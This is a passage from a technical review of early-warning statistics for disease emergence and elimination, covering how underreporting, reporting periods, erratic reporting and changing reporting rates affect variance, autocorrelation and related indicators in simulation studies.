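The reversal holds for daily counts, whose variance falls even when slow fluctuations are included. For weekly counts with complete reporting, the variance falls slightly and then doubles between R = 2 and R = 1.2. If only one case in ten is reported, the weekly variance falls throughout. Whether the warning is a rise or a fall in variance therefore depends on both the reporting period and the reporting probability. An agency that knew neither how many cases it missed nor how long infections lasted could not predict which to expect.

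At R = 5, the variance is slightly below the Poisson value because most people are infected. An unusually high number of infections then leaves so few susceptible people that new infections become slightly rarer. The variance of daily cases in the simulations was also slightly below the Poisson value.

Southall and colleagues report that their approximation worked well for aggregation periods of up to three days. Slow fluctuations had limited time to build up in their simulations. At R = 1.2, these fluctuations take about 25 days to fade, and R fell by 0.25 in that time. A slower decline in R would bring the variance closer to the values in the table.

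Looker, Rock and Dyson (2026) explain in *Critical-like growth in non-critical transitions* that the linear approximation also fails very close to the threshold, where the tendency to return to the average vanishes and effects that the approximation leaves out take over. At R = 1.02, for example, the approximation gives an average of 196 infected people with a standard deviation of 99. Fluctuations of that size are no longer small compared with the average, and one of them could end the epidemic.

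The same reasoning applies to a disease that is emerging. Southall and colleagues suggest that variance rises before emergence because cases become more common, and not necessarily because the system slows down. In the birth-death-immigration process, this depends on how many cases go unreported. For periods much shorter than the decay time, counting noise makes up most of the variance when

p × R/(1 − R) × (T/average length of an infection) < 1

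Suppose infections last a week on average and R is 0.9. The exact formulas from O'Dea and Drake show that counting noise then makes up most of the variance in daily counts if p is below 78%, in weekly counts if p is below 11%, and in four-weekly counts if p is below 3%. At R = 0.5, it makes up most of the variance in weekly counts even when every case is reported. The Poisson argument therefore describes most of the variance in counts over short periods, and in counts of diseases that are poorly reported or far from the threshold. It works poorly for well-reported weekly or monthly counts near the threshold, where slow fluctuations are much larger.

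### Smoothing the counts

Southall and colleagues propose calculating the warning statistics from the rate of incidence, the expected number of new infections per day given the current numbers of infected and susceptible people. This rate contains the slow fluctuations without the counting noise. In theory, its variance rises near the threshold, whether the disease is emerging or disappearing.

Nobody observes this rate directly, so Southall and colleagues estimated it with a 30-day rolling average of daily cases. In all three scenarios, the variance of the estimate rose as the threshold approached. The estimate tracked the true rate closely before emergence, but not early in the elimination scenarios. Rolling windows between 10 and 125 days long all had this problem.

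They attribute the error to how fast R was changing, since a 30-day average mixes days with different rates. They found good agreement in a simulation where R changed more slowly, but that simulation also began at R = 1.2 instead of 5, so it does not isolate the effect of speed.

The length of the fluctuations offers another explanation. A 30-day average is a 30-day total divided by 30, so the variance formula for totals applies to it. In the social distancing scenario, the paper's formula for the true rate gives a variance of 720 at R = 5, 0 at R = 2 and 213 at R = 1.2. The rolling average would have a variance of 34, 33 and 197. Fluctuations at R = 5 fade in little more than a day, so a 30-day average removes nearly all of them. At R = 1.2 they last for weeks, so they remain after averaging. The rolling average would therefore miss the early changes even if R fell very slowly.

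Smoothing caused a more serious problem in the vaccination scenario, where it produced a much stronger signal than the true rate did. The variance of the true rate mostly fell, with a Kendall's tau of −1, and rose only slightly just before the threshold. The rolling average showed a clear rise in variance, as it did under social distancing.

The simulations also assumed complete reporting. If only one case in ten were reported, the variance of the 30-day average in the social distancing scenario would fall from 5.1 at R = 5 to 3.3 at R = 2 and 3.0 at R = 1.2, instead of rising near the threshold. Southall and colleagues also removed the trend by subtracting the average of all the simulated epidemics. A health agency observes only one epidemic, so it must estimate both the trend and the fluctuations from the same data.

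### From daily to yearly counts

Longer reporting periods have two opposing effects on autocorrelation. They reduce the relative size of the counting noise, because random differences between individual days partly cancel out. But they also put more time between counts, so the slow fluctuations have longer to fade. The lag-1 autocorrelation is the share of the variance that comes from slow fluctuations multiplied by the correlation between the slow parts of neighboring counts.

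The table shows this for the earlier example with R at 0.9 (η = ν = 1 and λ = 0.9 per week). The values follow from O'Dea and Drake's formulas but do not appear in their paper.

| Reporting period | Slow share of variance, p = 1 | Slow share, p = 0.1 | Correlation of slow parts | Lag-1 autocorrelation, p = 1 | Lag-1 autocorrelation, p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 56% | 11% | 0.99 | 0.56 | 0.11 |
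| One week | 90% | 47% | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| Four weeks | 97% | 76% | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| 13 weeks | 99% | 89% | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| One year | 99% | 94% | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.11 |

With complete reporting, switching from weekly to four-weekly counts lowers the autocorrelation from 0.84 to 0.75. Weekly counts already contain little noise, so the longer gap between counts lowers the autocorrelation more than the larger counts raise it. With one case in ten reported, the same switch raises the autocorrelation from 0.44 to 0.59. Even without better reporting, the switch would recover more than a third of the autocorrelation that missing cases removed from the weekly series.

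### The cost of having fewer counts

A year contains 52 weekly counts but only 13 four-weekly ones. The typical error of an autocorrelation estimated from n independent counts is about 1/√n, so switching from weekly to four-weekly counts doubles the error from 0.14 to 0.28. That increase is about as large as the gain of 0.15 in the autocorrelation.

A warning depends on whether a disease near the threshold looks different from one further away. At R = 0.5 and p = 0.1, the autocorrelation is 0.06 for both weekly and four-weekly counts. At R = 0.9, the weekly value is higher by 0.38, or 2.7 typical errors, while the four-weekly value is higher by 0.53, but only 1.9 typical errors. A one-year window lowers these estimates somewhat, because the average over the year absorbs part of the slow fluctuations, but weekly counts still distinguish the two situations better. An agency that already has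 weekly counts of such a disease would gain nothing by adding them into months before calculating the autocorrelation.

The index of dispersion, by contrast, gives a clearer signal when counts cover longer periods, because it measures the size of the slow fluctuations and does not depend on one count resembling the next. At p = 0.1, allowing for the variation that a one-year window absorbs, its expected value rises from 1.1 at R = 0.5 to 1.6 at R = 0.9 in weekly counts, and from 1.2 to 3.2 in four-weekly counts. The typical errors at R = 0.5 are about 0.2 and 0.5, so the rise is 2.4 typical errors for weekly counts and 4 for four-weekly counts.

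Frossard, Saussereau and colleagues (2015), in *What is the robustness of early warning signals to temporal aggregation?*, found a similar difference in simulations of a harvested population approaching collapse. They averaged neighboring observations in groups of up to ten to imitate lake sediments in which one sample covers several years. When the population slowed down before its collapse, the standard deviation still gave a significant warning after tenfold averaging, and its average trend became more consistent. The autocorrelation worked only up to twofold averaging, partly because of a lack of data. They calculated each statistic from a block of 30 observations, so tenfold averaging left only three values per block, too few for a meaningful autocorrelation.

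The climate study *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* also finds that detecting a rise in autocorrelation takes more data than detecting a rise in variance. When a 50-year window is just long enough to detect the rise in variance, detecting the rise in autocorrelation takes a window of about 75 years.

Arkilanian, Clements and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of time series length and resolution*, tested separately how the length of a record and how often it was sampled affect warnings of collapse. They used simulated populations and laboratory cultures of a single-celled predator, all driven to collapse. Shorter records gave worse warnings, and the simulations suggested a minimum of five to ten generations. Sampling less often did not clearly weaken the signals, although the standard deviation missed more collapses. This is encouraging for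 monthly data, but the comparison is imperfect because they skipped some observations of population size, whereas a monthly case report counts every case reported that month and loses only the dates.

### Reporting periods and the serial interval

For statistics based on autocorrelation, Brett and colleagues recommend reporting periods longer than the serial interval, and they say the benefit outweighs the drawback of having fewer counts. In their model, the average serial interval equals the average length of an infection. They suggest that when the period is shorter, a case and the person it infects are less likely to fall into neighboring counts, which weakens the correlation. They say a rigorous explanation would require solving the model with aggregation and reporting included.

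O'Dea and Drake's formulas provide such a solution for the birth-death-immigration process. For a given R and p, the autocorrelation depends only on the reporting period divided by the average length of an infection. At R = 0.9 and p = 0.1, weekly counts have an autocorrelation of 0.44 if infections last one week, but only 0.18 if they last four weeks. Four-weekly counts of the longer disease raise it back to 0.44. The formulas suggest that the weekly autocorrelation of the longer disease is low because counting noise makes up 82% of the variance, not because linked cases are separated. The slow parts of neighboring weekly counts still have a correlation of 0.98.

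Aggregation helps in this case, even after allowing for the loss of data. Between R = 0.5 and R = 0.9, the autocorrelation in a year of data rises by 1.1 times its typical error with weekly counts and 1.4 times with four-weekly counts. Neither rise is large enough for a dependable warning. At p = 0.1, the best reporting period by this measure is about as long as an average infection. The advice from Brett and colleagues therefore suits diseases with long infections and many unreported cases, but it does not justify making the reporting period as long as possible.

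In their main simulations, the monthly windows covered over four times as long as the weekly ones, which gave aggregation an advantage it does not have with a one-year window. But they report qualitatively similar findings when the windows covered equal lengths of time.

In the birth-death-immigration process, people can infect others as soon as they are infected, but most diseases have a latent period first, which complicates the rule. Linked measles cases are often two weekly counts apart, so the correlation between neighboring weeks may understate the connection between cases. *Identifying COVID-19 peaks using early warning signals* (Looker, Rock and Dyson, 2025) extends the theory for current infections to a model with a latent period.

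Reporting periods longer than the serial interval cause a different problem for researchers estimating R directly. EpiEstim, a widely used program, compares new cases with earlier ones according to the serial interval, so it needs case counts and the serial interval in the same time unit. In *Estimating the epidemic reproduction number from temporally aggregated incidence data*, Nash, Bhatt and colleagues (2023) added a method that reconstructs daily cases from totals over longer periods. *Influenza A/H3N2 epidemiology in England during the 2025 to 2026 season* used weekly counts of a disease with an average serial interval of 3.6 days. It divided each count evenly among the seven days and smoothed the result with a 14-day rolling average.

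Reconstructed daily counts can show whether R is rising or falling, but they cannot restore the fluctuations within each week. The variance and autocorrelation of the reconstructed counts would partly reflect the reconstruction method. Smoothing alone makes neighboring days similar, because two successive 14-day averages share 13 of their 14 days.

Very long reporting periods remove almost all the information about how quickly fluctuations fade. In yearly counts with complete reporting, the autocorrelation rises only from 0.02 at R = 0.5 to 0.12 at R = 0.9, and it would take about 400 years of counts for that difference to equal twice the typical error. The index of dispersion still rises from 4.8 to 147 over the same range of R, or from 1.4 to 16 if one case in ten is reported. But calculating it requires several yearly counts with a roughly constant R, and a disease whose R is rising may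 cross the threshold before those counts are available.

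## Simulation: fixed reporting rates and erratic reporting

Brett and colleagues simulated emerging diseases, distorted the case counts in controlled ways, and checked whether ten warning statistics could still identify which diseases were emerging.

### How the experiment worked

The simulated population had about a million people, and one person a week on average caught the infection from an outside source. In the emerging group, R rose from 0 to 1 over 20 years, which could represent a virus slowly evolving to evade a vaccinated population's immunity, or an animal virus adapting to people. R stayed at 0 in the comparison group, so every case there came from outside.

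At the end of each week or month, the program replaced the true count with a random number of reports, drawn from a negative binomial distribution with a mean of p times the true count. The reporting probability p took 21 values from 1 to 1/256, and the dispersion parameter φ was 100 (fairly regular reporting), 1 or 0.01 (very erratic). Neither p nor φ changed during a series. Infections lasted 7 or 30 days on average. Brett and colleagues ran all 252 combinations of these settings, with 1,000 series in each group.

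A calculation from the birth-death-immigration process, with infections lasting a week, gives the comparison group an average of one case a week, or about 1,040 in 20 years. In the emerging group, the average rises to about 40 cases a week by the end, for a total of about 4,300, two thirds of them in the last five years. Even at p = 1/256, an emerging disease would produce about 17 reports, mostly late in the record, while a disease that was not emerging would produce about four, scattered through the record.

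### Results with fairly regular reporting

The table gives results for weekly reports of a disease that lasts a week, with about one case in 21 reported (p = 0.047). AUC values near 0 mean that a fall in the indicator is the warning sign.

| Statistic | AUC, fairly regular reporting (φ = 100) | AUC, very erratic reporting (φ = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, variance | near 1 | above 0.85 |
| First-differenced variance (change in variance from one window to the next) | near 1 | about 0.66 |
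| Lag-1 autocorrelation | 0.83 | poor |
| Index of dispersion | starting to drop sharply | about 0.71 |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.00 | poor |
| Skewness (asymmetry of the counts) | 0.00 | poor |
| Kurtosis (weight of extreme counts) | 0.01 | poor |

The mean and variance were nearly perfect warning signals at every value of p, as long as reporting was not very erratic. The lengths of the infection and the reporting period made little difference.

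The lag-1 autocorrelation had an AUC of 1.000 when p was 1 and 0.831 when p was 0.047. The AUC may have fallen because, for most of the record, the rise in autocorrelation is too small to detect. By O'Dea and Drake's formulas, the expected autocorrelation at p = 0.047 is only 0.03 when R reaches 0.5, halfway through the 20 years, and 0.27 when R reaches 0.9, two years before the end. An estimate from a window of 69 independent observations has a typical error of about 0.12.

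An alarm with an AUC of 0.831 can still miss most emerging diseases. Suppose that the Kendall's tau scores of emerging and non-emerging diseases follow bell curves of equal width, and that an agency sets its alarm to go off for 5% of non-emerging diseases. The alarm would then catch about 39% of emerging diseases. If the agency monitored 100 diseases and five were emerging, it would get about two correct alarms and five false ones.

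Autocorrelation did worst when infections lasted 30 days and reports were weekly, performing poorly once p fell below about 0.06. The autocovariance (autocorrelation before dividing by the variance) and the decay time behaved similarly. When reporting was fairly regular and p was above 0.33, all three had an AUC above 0.77 for every combination of infection length and reporting period.

The index of dispersion also failed at low reporting probabilities, with performance dropping sharply at around 4.7% for weekly reports and around 2.7% for monthly reports of a 30-day infection. Estimated reporting was far above both values for measles in the United States (45%), but barely above the weekly one for COVID-19 in Toronto in spring 2020 (5.6%).

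Brett and colleagues conclude that seven of the ten statistics work in most realistic conditions. Several of the seven are closely related, such as the decay time and the autocorrelation, or the variance and its first difference, so the evidence is less varied than that number suggests. The mean did as well as any other statistic, so under these conditions an agency could have just plotted its average number of cases.

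### Statistics that improve as reporting gets worse

The coefficient of variation separated the groups far better on complete and fairly regular case reports (AUC 0.005) than on weekly snapshots of the number infected (AUC 0.18), and it improved further as p fell. Skewness and kurtosis behaved in much the same way. At p = 0.047, the coefficient of variation performed as well as the mean and variance, and skewness and kurtosis performed nearly as well.

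Counting noise causes this improvement because it makes all three statistics depend on the mean when most cases go unreported. The coefficient of variation and the skewness are then both about 1/√μ, where μ is the average number of reports, and the kurtosis exceeds that of a normal distribution by about 1/μ. As R goes from 0 to 0.9, μ rises tenfold, so the coefficient of variation and skewness fall to about a third of their starting values and the excess kurtosis falls to a tenth.

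An agency could not rely on such a signal, because its direction depends on the amount of counting noise. Theory for the number infected predicts that skewness and kurtosis rise as R approaches 1, but in these simulations they fell. The improvement also disappeared when reporting was very erratic, and weakened when cases were totaled monthly. An analyst would need to know p and φ to tell whether a rise or a fall was the warning, and nobody is likely to know them for a newly emerging disease.

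Counting noise also helps explain why studies of disease elimination rank the statistics differently. Southall and colleagues report that, in simulations of elimination, the coefficient of variation was the most robust statistic when cases were missing, while the variance and autocorrelation were sensitive to underreporting. The coefficient of variation rises before elimination, and counting noise adds to this rise.

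The index of dispersion performed best at φ = 1, between the regular and very erratic extremes, especially when p was low. Brett and colleagues explain that negative binomial reporting adds roughly μ/φ to the index, where μ is the expected number of reports. Moderately erratic reporting therefore makes the index rise more steeply as cases become more common. At p = 0.047, O'Dea and Drake's formulas give an index that rises from 1.05 at R = 0 to 1.47 at R = 0.9 if φ is 100, and from 1.14 to 2.38 if φ is 1. At φ = 0.01 the expected rise is even larger, but the counts are so volatile that the rise is hard to detect.

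The drawback is that at φ = 1 the index of dispersion now depends on arrivals from outside. If arrivals double while R stays at 0.9, the index rises from 2.4 to 2.9.

### Why erratic reporting is a separate problem

Brett and colleagues illustrate their most extreme setting with a week with ten true cases, where p is 0.1 and φ is 0.01. The expected number of reports is one, but the variance is 101 and there is a 95.5% chance of no reports. In the few weeks with any reports, the average number is therefore about 22, more than twice the number of true cases. At φ = 1, the chance of no reports is 50% and the variance is 2.

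Finding more cases does not solve this problem. The table gives the expected lag-1 autocorrelation of weekly reports at R = 0.9, calculated from O'Dea and Drake's formulas assuming one arrival a week and infections that last a week.

| Dispersion parameter | p = 1 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ = 100 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| φ = 1 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| φ = 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
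| φ = 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

Raising the reporting rate p from 0.01 to 1 increases the autocorrelation tenfold when reporting is fairly regular, but makes almost no difference when it is erratic (φ of 0.1 or less). The error in each report is then several times larger than the expected count, and it grows in proportion to that count as more cases are recorded. An agency with such erratic reporting would gain more from making its reports steadier than from making them more complete.

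Random reporting errors affect the mean less because it does not depend on how similar consecutive counts are, and because the errors partly cancel over many reports. At φ = 0.01, the mean and variance of weekly reports still had an AUC above 0.85. With monthly reports, all the statistics performed poorly.

The poor monthly results partly reflect how the simulation applied its errors. It drew one error per report, so at a given φ a monthly total was as erratic, relative to its size, as a weekly one. Twenty years contain about 1,040 weekly reports but only 240 monthly ones, so there are fewer monthly errors to cancel out. If an agency instead added up four weekly reports, each with a φ of 0.01, the total would have a φ of about 0.04. The monthly results therefore apply to an agency that processes a whole month of cases in one batch, and do not show that adding up existing weekly reports would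 do the same damage.

Brett and colleagues consider φ = 0.01 unlikely for an emerging disease and call it a stringent test. But the next value they tried was 1, so the experiment does not show where between the two the statistics fail. The formulas suggest that autocorrelation is already nearly useless at φ = 0.1.

The simulation also drew each report's error independently. Real bursts of reporting may last for weeks, for instance while an agency traces the contacts of a case. Suppose there are exactly ten true cases every week, p averages 0.1, φ is 1, and reporting effort has a correlation of 0.5 from one week to the next. The reports would then have a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.25, slightly more than the 0.21 that an epidemic at R = 0.9 would produce with independent errors. Long bursts could therefore cause false alarms, whereas the independent errors in the simulation could only hide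 a signal.

### How hard the test was

Brett and colleagues conclude that imperfect data are "not a barrier" to early warning for many diseases. This was true of steady underreporting in their experiment, but several features of the design made early warning easier than it would be for a health agency.

Brett and colleagues chose comparison diseases that did not spread between people, so that any loss of performance would be due to reporting. The ranking of the statistics does not seem to depend on this choice, since it stayed much the same when the comparison diseases had a constant R of 0.5, including in runs where the emerging diseases also started at 0.5 and took only ten years to reach the threshold. But R was constant in every comparison disease, so these simulations could not show whether the statistics can distinguish an approaching threshold from some other change.

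Later simulations by some of the same researchers gave much lower scores. Brett, Ajelli and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting critical slowing down in high-dimensional epidemiological systems*, simulated a measles-like disease returning as vaccine uptake fell from 92% to 70% over 15 years. They used five models, from a simple one where everyone mixes equally to a detailed simulation of the people of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Every case was reported, and R started between about 0.75 and 0.89. One year before the threshold, the mean and variance had AUCs of 0.75 to 0.83, and the autocorrelation and index of dispersion had AUCs of 0.67 to 0.81. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, an alarm based on the mean or variance with a 5% false positive rate would catch a quarter to two fifths of the returning epidemics.

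Those scores are not directly comparable with the near-perfect ones from 2018, because the 2020 study compared each statistic's value at a single moment with its values before uptake fell, while the 2018 study scored the trend over a whole record that ended at the threshold. The gap still shows that complete reporting does not guarantee a reliable warning when the disease starts close to the threshold. The coefficient of variation and kurtosis were again erratic. Even with no cases missing, they fell before the threshold in four of the models and rose in the fifth.

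Brett and Rohani (2020), in *Dynamical footprints enable detection of disease emergence*, also made detection harder by giving each of 10,000 simulated series its own reporting probability, import rate, population size and starting R. In the comparison series, R varied randomly around a constant level. An algorithm learned which weighting of eight statistics gave the best combined warning, and its average AUC was 0.68. This average covers all ten years of each series, including years when R was still far from the threshold, so performance was better near the end. But it is a more realistic estimate of how well a single rule might work across diseases whose reporting and import rates are unknown.

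The coefficient of variation and kurtosis were the two worst statistics in that study when used alone. In the combined warning based on eight statistics, however, these two and skewness received most of the weight, and the three together did almost as well as all eight. Brett and Rohani explain that the algorithm detected imbalances between the three statistics.

The 2018 experiment also kept arrivals from outside at one a week. An unknown but constant arrival rate would do little harm to a method based on trends, although fewer arrivals would mean fewer cases to analyze. A rising arrival rate would be a serious problem for the mean and variance. If R stayed at 0 while weekly arrivals rose from one to 40, average cases would climb as high as in the emerging group. Brett and colleagues acknowledge that the statistics most robust to poor data may not be the best overall, because some of the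 less robust ones do not depend on arrivals.

Constant reporting favors the mean in the same way, but O'Dea and Drake object that better reporting would raise the mean even if transmission did not change. Surveillance may also stop altogether. Brett and colleagues note that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention dropped mumps from its regular case reports in 2002 because the disease had become rare. Large outbreaks followed, notably in the Midwest in 2006, and the agency put mumps back. An agency may also miss more cases in some age or population groups than in others, and Southall and colleagues found in their 2021 review that nobody had yet tested the effect of this.

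Finally, 20 years is a long time for a slow rise in R. Tredennick, O'Dea and colleagues (2022), in *Anticipating infectious disease re-emergence and elimination*, fitted models to weekly measles reports from four cities in Niger and used them to simulate the return of measles after a large outbreak. Such an outbreak leaves few people susceptible, and R climbs back to 1 as children are born. The fewer it leaves susceptible, the longer R takes to climb and the longer the record available for analysis. The mean, variance, index of dispersion and autocorrelation often had AUCs near 1 when the climb was slow but did worse when it was fast.

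In the fastest return to the threshold that Tredennick and colleagues tried, the number of susceptible people started at half its fitted value, and AUCs were low in most of the cities. All simulated outbreaks in Niamey depleted the susceptible population more than this, but only 26% did in Zinder, 21% in Maradi and 0.9% in Agadez. In those three cities, R would usually return to the threshold too quickly for a dependable warning. This result concerns the length of the record more than the quality of reporting, because the statistics were calculated from expected cases.

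### Reporting errors in a COVID-like epidemic

Looker and colleagues tested reporting errors in a much faster epidemic. They simulated a disease resembling the Alpha variant of COVID-19 in a population of 100,000, starting with ten infectious people. Reports were daily, p was 0.8 or 0.6, and φ was 1 or 10. They ran 10,000 simulations of each of four scenarios for how transmission changed.

Their alarm went off when the variance differed from its long-run average by more than two standard deviations on three consecutive days. The timing of the alarms was almost the same with reporting errors as with perfect knowledge of the number infected, for all four combinations of p and φ. This agrees with the 2018 finding that the variance is robust to missing cases and moderately erratic reporting.

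However, most of the successful warnings were of an epidemic's peak. Looker and colleagues also simulated a disease emerging as restrictions eased, but only 15% of those simulations gave an alarm before R reached 1. They doubt that even these alarms came from critical slowing down, since so few people were infected at the time. Reporting errors made little difference here because the alarm was usually late anyway.

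The speed of the change probably explains much of the failure. In the settings given, R starts at 0.5, begins to rise on day 30, and reaches 1 about two weeks later. An infection in this model lasts 15 days on average, including five days before the person becomes infectious. R therefore rises to 1 within roughly the length of one infection, which leaves no time for fluctuations to grow longer. In the 2018 experiment, the rise took about 240 or 1,040 infectious periods.

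Looker and colleagues did not try smaller values of φ because at φ = 0.1 the model sometimes produced more reported cases at the peak than there were people. This is a good reason to reject such a low value for a large epidemic, but it does not rule out very erratic reporting in the period before a disease emerges, when a burst of 20 reports is possible and early warning matters most.

Looker and colleagues also subtracted the average of all the simulations first, which no agency could do. Every scenario included a threshold crossing, so the results give no false alarm rate. They also point out that p, φ and reporting delays are unlikely to stay constant in a real outbreak.

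### People who report and people who do not

Another way to represent underreporting is to divide infected people into those who see a doctor and those who do not. *Early-warning signals for infectious diseases with a social-media compartment* (Olajide, Lutscher and Smith?, 2026) does this in a simulated population of about 1,000. 80% of newly infected people report their illness immediately, and some of the others report later. The model's rates imply that about 86% eventually report. The 80% is fixed throughout, so the study does not show how performance changes with p.

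The analysis compared three kinds of randomness. Additive noise is the same size however many people are infected, multiplicative noise grows with the number infected, and demographic noise comes from chance births, deaths, infections and recoveries. All three affect the epidemic itself, whereas erratic reporting distorts only the record of it. The analysis used the number of people in the reporting group who were infected at each moment, not weekly totals.

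In most of their simulations with additive or multiplicative noise, Olajide and colleagues saw infections jump some time after R had passed 1. They treated this jump as the event to predict, so a statistic that rose before the jump counted as correct, unless it rose before R reached 1, which counted as a false positive. Brett and colleagues would have counted a rise before R reached 1 as a success, so the AUC values in the two studies measure different things.

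By this standard, the variance did better than the autocorrelation in the reporting group. With weak multiplicative noise, the variance rose before the jump in every simulation and before the threshold in 26%. The autocorrelation rose before the jump in 62% and before the threshold in 48%. With weak additive noise, the variance had an AUC of about 0.71 and the autocorrelation about 0.57. Stronger noise of either kind lowered the AUC of the variance. With demographic noise, the variance was still ahead, but about 70% of the jumps came before the threshold, and Olajide and colleagues had to leave those simulations out.

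The group that did not report gave an earlier but less specific signal. Its infections usually jumped before those in the reporting group. With weak multiplicative noise, however, its variance rose before the threshold in 96% of simulations, so a rise alone was weak evidence that a jump was near. Olajide and colleagues also modeled social-media posts about the disease, which might reveal infections that doctors miss. Warning statistics calculated from the posts were little better than guessing, even when only the reporting group posted.

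Variance also outperformed autocorrelation in the 2018 results, but this advantage may not be general. According to Olajide and colleagues, Chakraborty, Gao and colleagues (2024) found in *An early warning indicator trained on stochastic disease-spreading models with different noises* that autocorrelation did better than variance in most of their models, except with multiplicative noise. The rapid rise in R may again have put autocorrelation at a disadvantage in the 2026 study. The study's settings imply that R rose from about 0.1 to 1 in 14.5 days, less time than an average patient in the reporting group stayed infected.

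## Simulation: changing reporting rates and false cases

A rise in reported cases can mean that a disease is spreading more easily, that doctors are finding a larger share of its cases, or both. In the 2018 experiment by Brett and colleagues, the reporting probability p stayed constant throughout each series, so better detection could not be mistaken for easier spread.

Sudden changes in p can cause large errors in estimates of R. Pitzer, Chitwood and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of changes in diagnostic testing practices on estimates of COVID-19*, simulated an epidemic in a million people and estimated R from the confirmed cases. The estimates were accurate when the confirmed share of infections stayed constant, too high when it rose and too low when it fell. An abrupt change in testing criteria briefly made the estimates wrong by up to a factor of two.

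Slow changes in p have much less effect on estimates of R that compare new cases with those about one serial interval earlier. If p rises from 10% to 50% over ten years, it grows by less than 1% a week, and the estimated R barely changes. But the warning statistics are used to detect trends over years, so even a slow drift in p can distort them.

### Ten years of reports in four scenarios

O'Dea and Drake simulated 520 weeks in which R and p either stayed constant or changed slowly and linearly. As in the earlier worked example, one infection arrived per week and lasted a week on average. The table gives the expected values at the start and end of each scenario. The last three columns follow from their formulas.

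| What changes | R | p | Mean reports per week | Index of dispersion | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Normalized second factorial moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission rises | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 to 5 | 1.43 to 5.4 | 0.22 to 0.76 | 1.43 to 1.87 |
| Reporting rises | 0.9 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 1 to 5 | 1.87 to 5.4 | 0.44 to 0.76 | 1.87 |
| Both rise | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.2 to 5 | 1.09 to 5.4 | 0.06 to 0.76 | 1.43 to 1.87 |
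| Transmission rises, reporting falls | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.5 to 0.1 | 1 | 1.43 to 1.87 | 0.22 to 0.44 | 1.43 to 1.87 |

In the first two scenarios, the mean, index of dispersion and autocorrelation all rise, so only the trend in the normalized second factorial moment distinguishes more transmission from better reporting. The mean also rises at different rates. Halfway through, it has reached 1.7 if transmission is increasing and 3 if reporting is improving. But this difference helps only an analyst who already knows that the underlying change was steady.

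When transmission and reporting rise together, the mean grows 25-fold and gives a clearer signal than the second factorial moment. The mean would exaggerate the rise in transmission, but the warning would be correct.

The mean gives no warning in the fourth scenario. True cases rise from two to ten a week, but the falling reporting probability exactly cancels the rise, so the agency receives an average of one report a week for ten years. O'Dea and Drake suggest this could happen if an agency cuts back on contact tracing. It would then find fewer cases and isolate fewer infectious people, so the disease would spread more while reports stayed level.

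### The cost of using pairs of cases

The second factorial moment has the right expected value in all four scenarios, but a single series gives a very poor estimate of it. O'Dea and Drake calculated it from the most recent 52 weeks and repeated each simulation 1,000 times. The estimates spanned a range about five times as wide as the change O'Dea and Drake were trying to detect. They concluded that the indicator could not reliably signal rising transmission from one series.

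The scatter is wide because the indicator counts pairs of reports from the same week, and these pairs are rare and unevenly spread. At R = 0.5 and p = 0.5, a year contains about 37 such pairs on average, while one unusual week with ten reports contains 45.

Averaging over many places reduces the scatter. O'Dea and Drake treated their 1,000 simulations as reports from 1,000 similar places, calculated the indicator for each and averaged the results. A threshold of 1.5 then reliably separated the first 250 weeks of rising transmission from the rest. R had reached only about 0.69 by week 250, so the warning would have come well before the epidemic threshold of R = 1.

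The simulations did not include smaller numbers of places. If the series are independent, the scatter of their average is proportional to one over the square root of their number. Averaging about 25 series would therefore reduce the scatter to the size of the change, 100 to half that size, and 1,000 to about a sixth. A rise of this size would probably be hard to make out in data from a country with 50 reporting regions.

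### Which series count as parallel

O'Dea and Drake suggest using data from several cities over the same period. But cities exchange travelers and share school holidays, so their case counts tend to rise and fall together. Masuda, Aihara and MacLaren (2024) explain in *Anticipating regime shifts by mixing early warning signals from different nodes* that averaging helps much less when series are correlated, because their errors are similar.

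Their formula for the variance shows how quickly correlation between cities removes the benefit of averaging. For fluctuations that follow a bell curve, the correlation between two variance estimates is the square of the correlation between the two series. If every pair among 1,000 cities had a correlation of 0.3, averaging all of them would help only as much as averaging 11 independent cities. If the second factorial moment behaves similarly, its scatter after averaging would still be about one and a half times the change an agency wanted to detect.

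O'Dea and Drake repeated the test with places that differed from one another. Arrival and recovery rates varied threefold across the series, from 0.5 to 1.5 per week, and the starting values of R and p differed slightly. The averages behaved much as before. The later part of this test is less informative about early warning, because the stated settings imply that R passed 1 in roughly 30% of the series with rising transmission, though not before about week 290.

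However, transmission or reporting changed at the same rate in every simulated series, whereas a real disease may approach the threshold in some cities and not in others. If R rose from 0.5 to 0.9 in only a tenth of 1,000 cities, the average indicator would rise by about 0.04, which is less than its scatter of about 0.07, so the average would not reveal the growing danger in those cities.

The set of places being averaged must also stay the same. The second factorial moment is higher where fewer infections arrive from outside. At R = 0.5, its expected value is 5.3 for a town with one arrival every ten weeks and 1.43 for a city with one arrival a week. If an agency added ten of these towns to a network of 100 of these cities, the average would rise from 1.43 to 1.78, nearly the value for R = 0.9. It is safest to compare each place with its own past.

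Bandara, Yu and Masuda (2026), in *Baseline-referenced spatial early warning signals for tipping points on heterogeneous networks*, reached a similar conclusion about a faster method, which measures how much places differ at a single moment and so does not need a year of data. They simulated four kinds of system, including an epidemic, on 40 networks. Permanent differences between places distorted the statistics so badly that in some scenarios the variance fell as the tipping point approached. Subtracting each place's early average largely fixed this for the variance, and a random fifth of the places gave almost as good a signal as all of them. An epidemic approaching its threshold from below was still among the hardest cases.

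Bandara and colleagues used the true state of each place, without reporting errors. Subtracting a baseline removes constant differences in reporting, but not the effect of a change in reporting. Suppose two cities have a constant 10 and 100 cases a week, and the proportion reported, p, doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 in both. Their reports rise from 1 to 2 and from 10 to 20, so the increases are 1 and 10, and the cities appear to diverge. Dividing by the baseline, which Bandara and colleagues also tried, gives 2 in both cities and avoids this false signal. But it works only if reporting improves by the same factor everywhere, and it becomes unstable when the baseline is close to zero, as it often is for a rare disease.

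### When the mean is trustworthy

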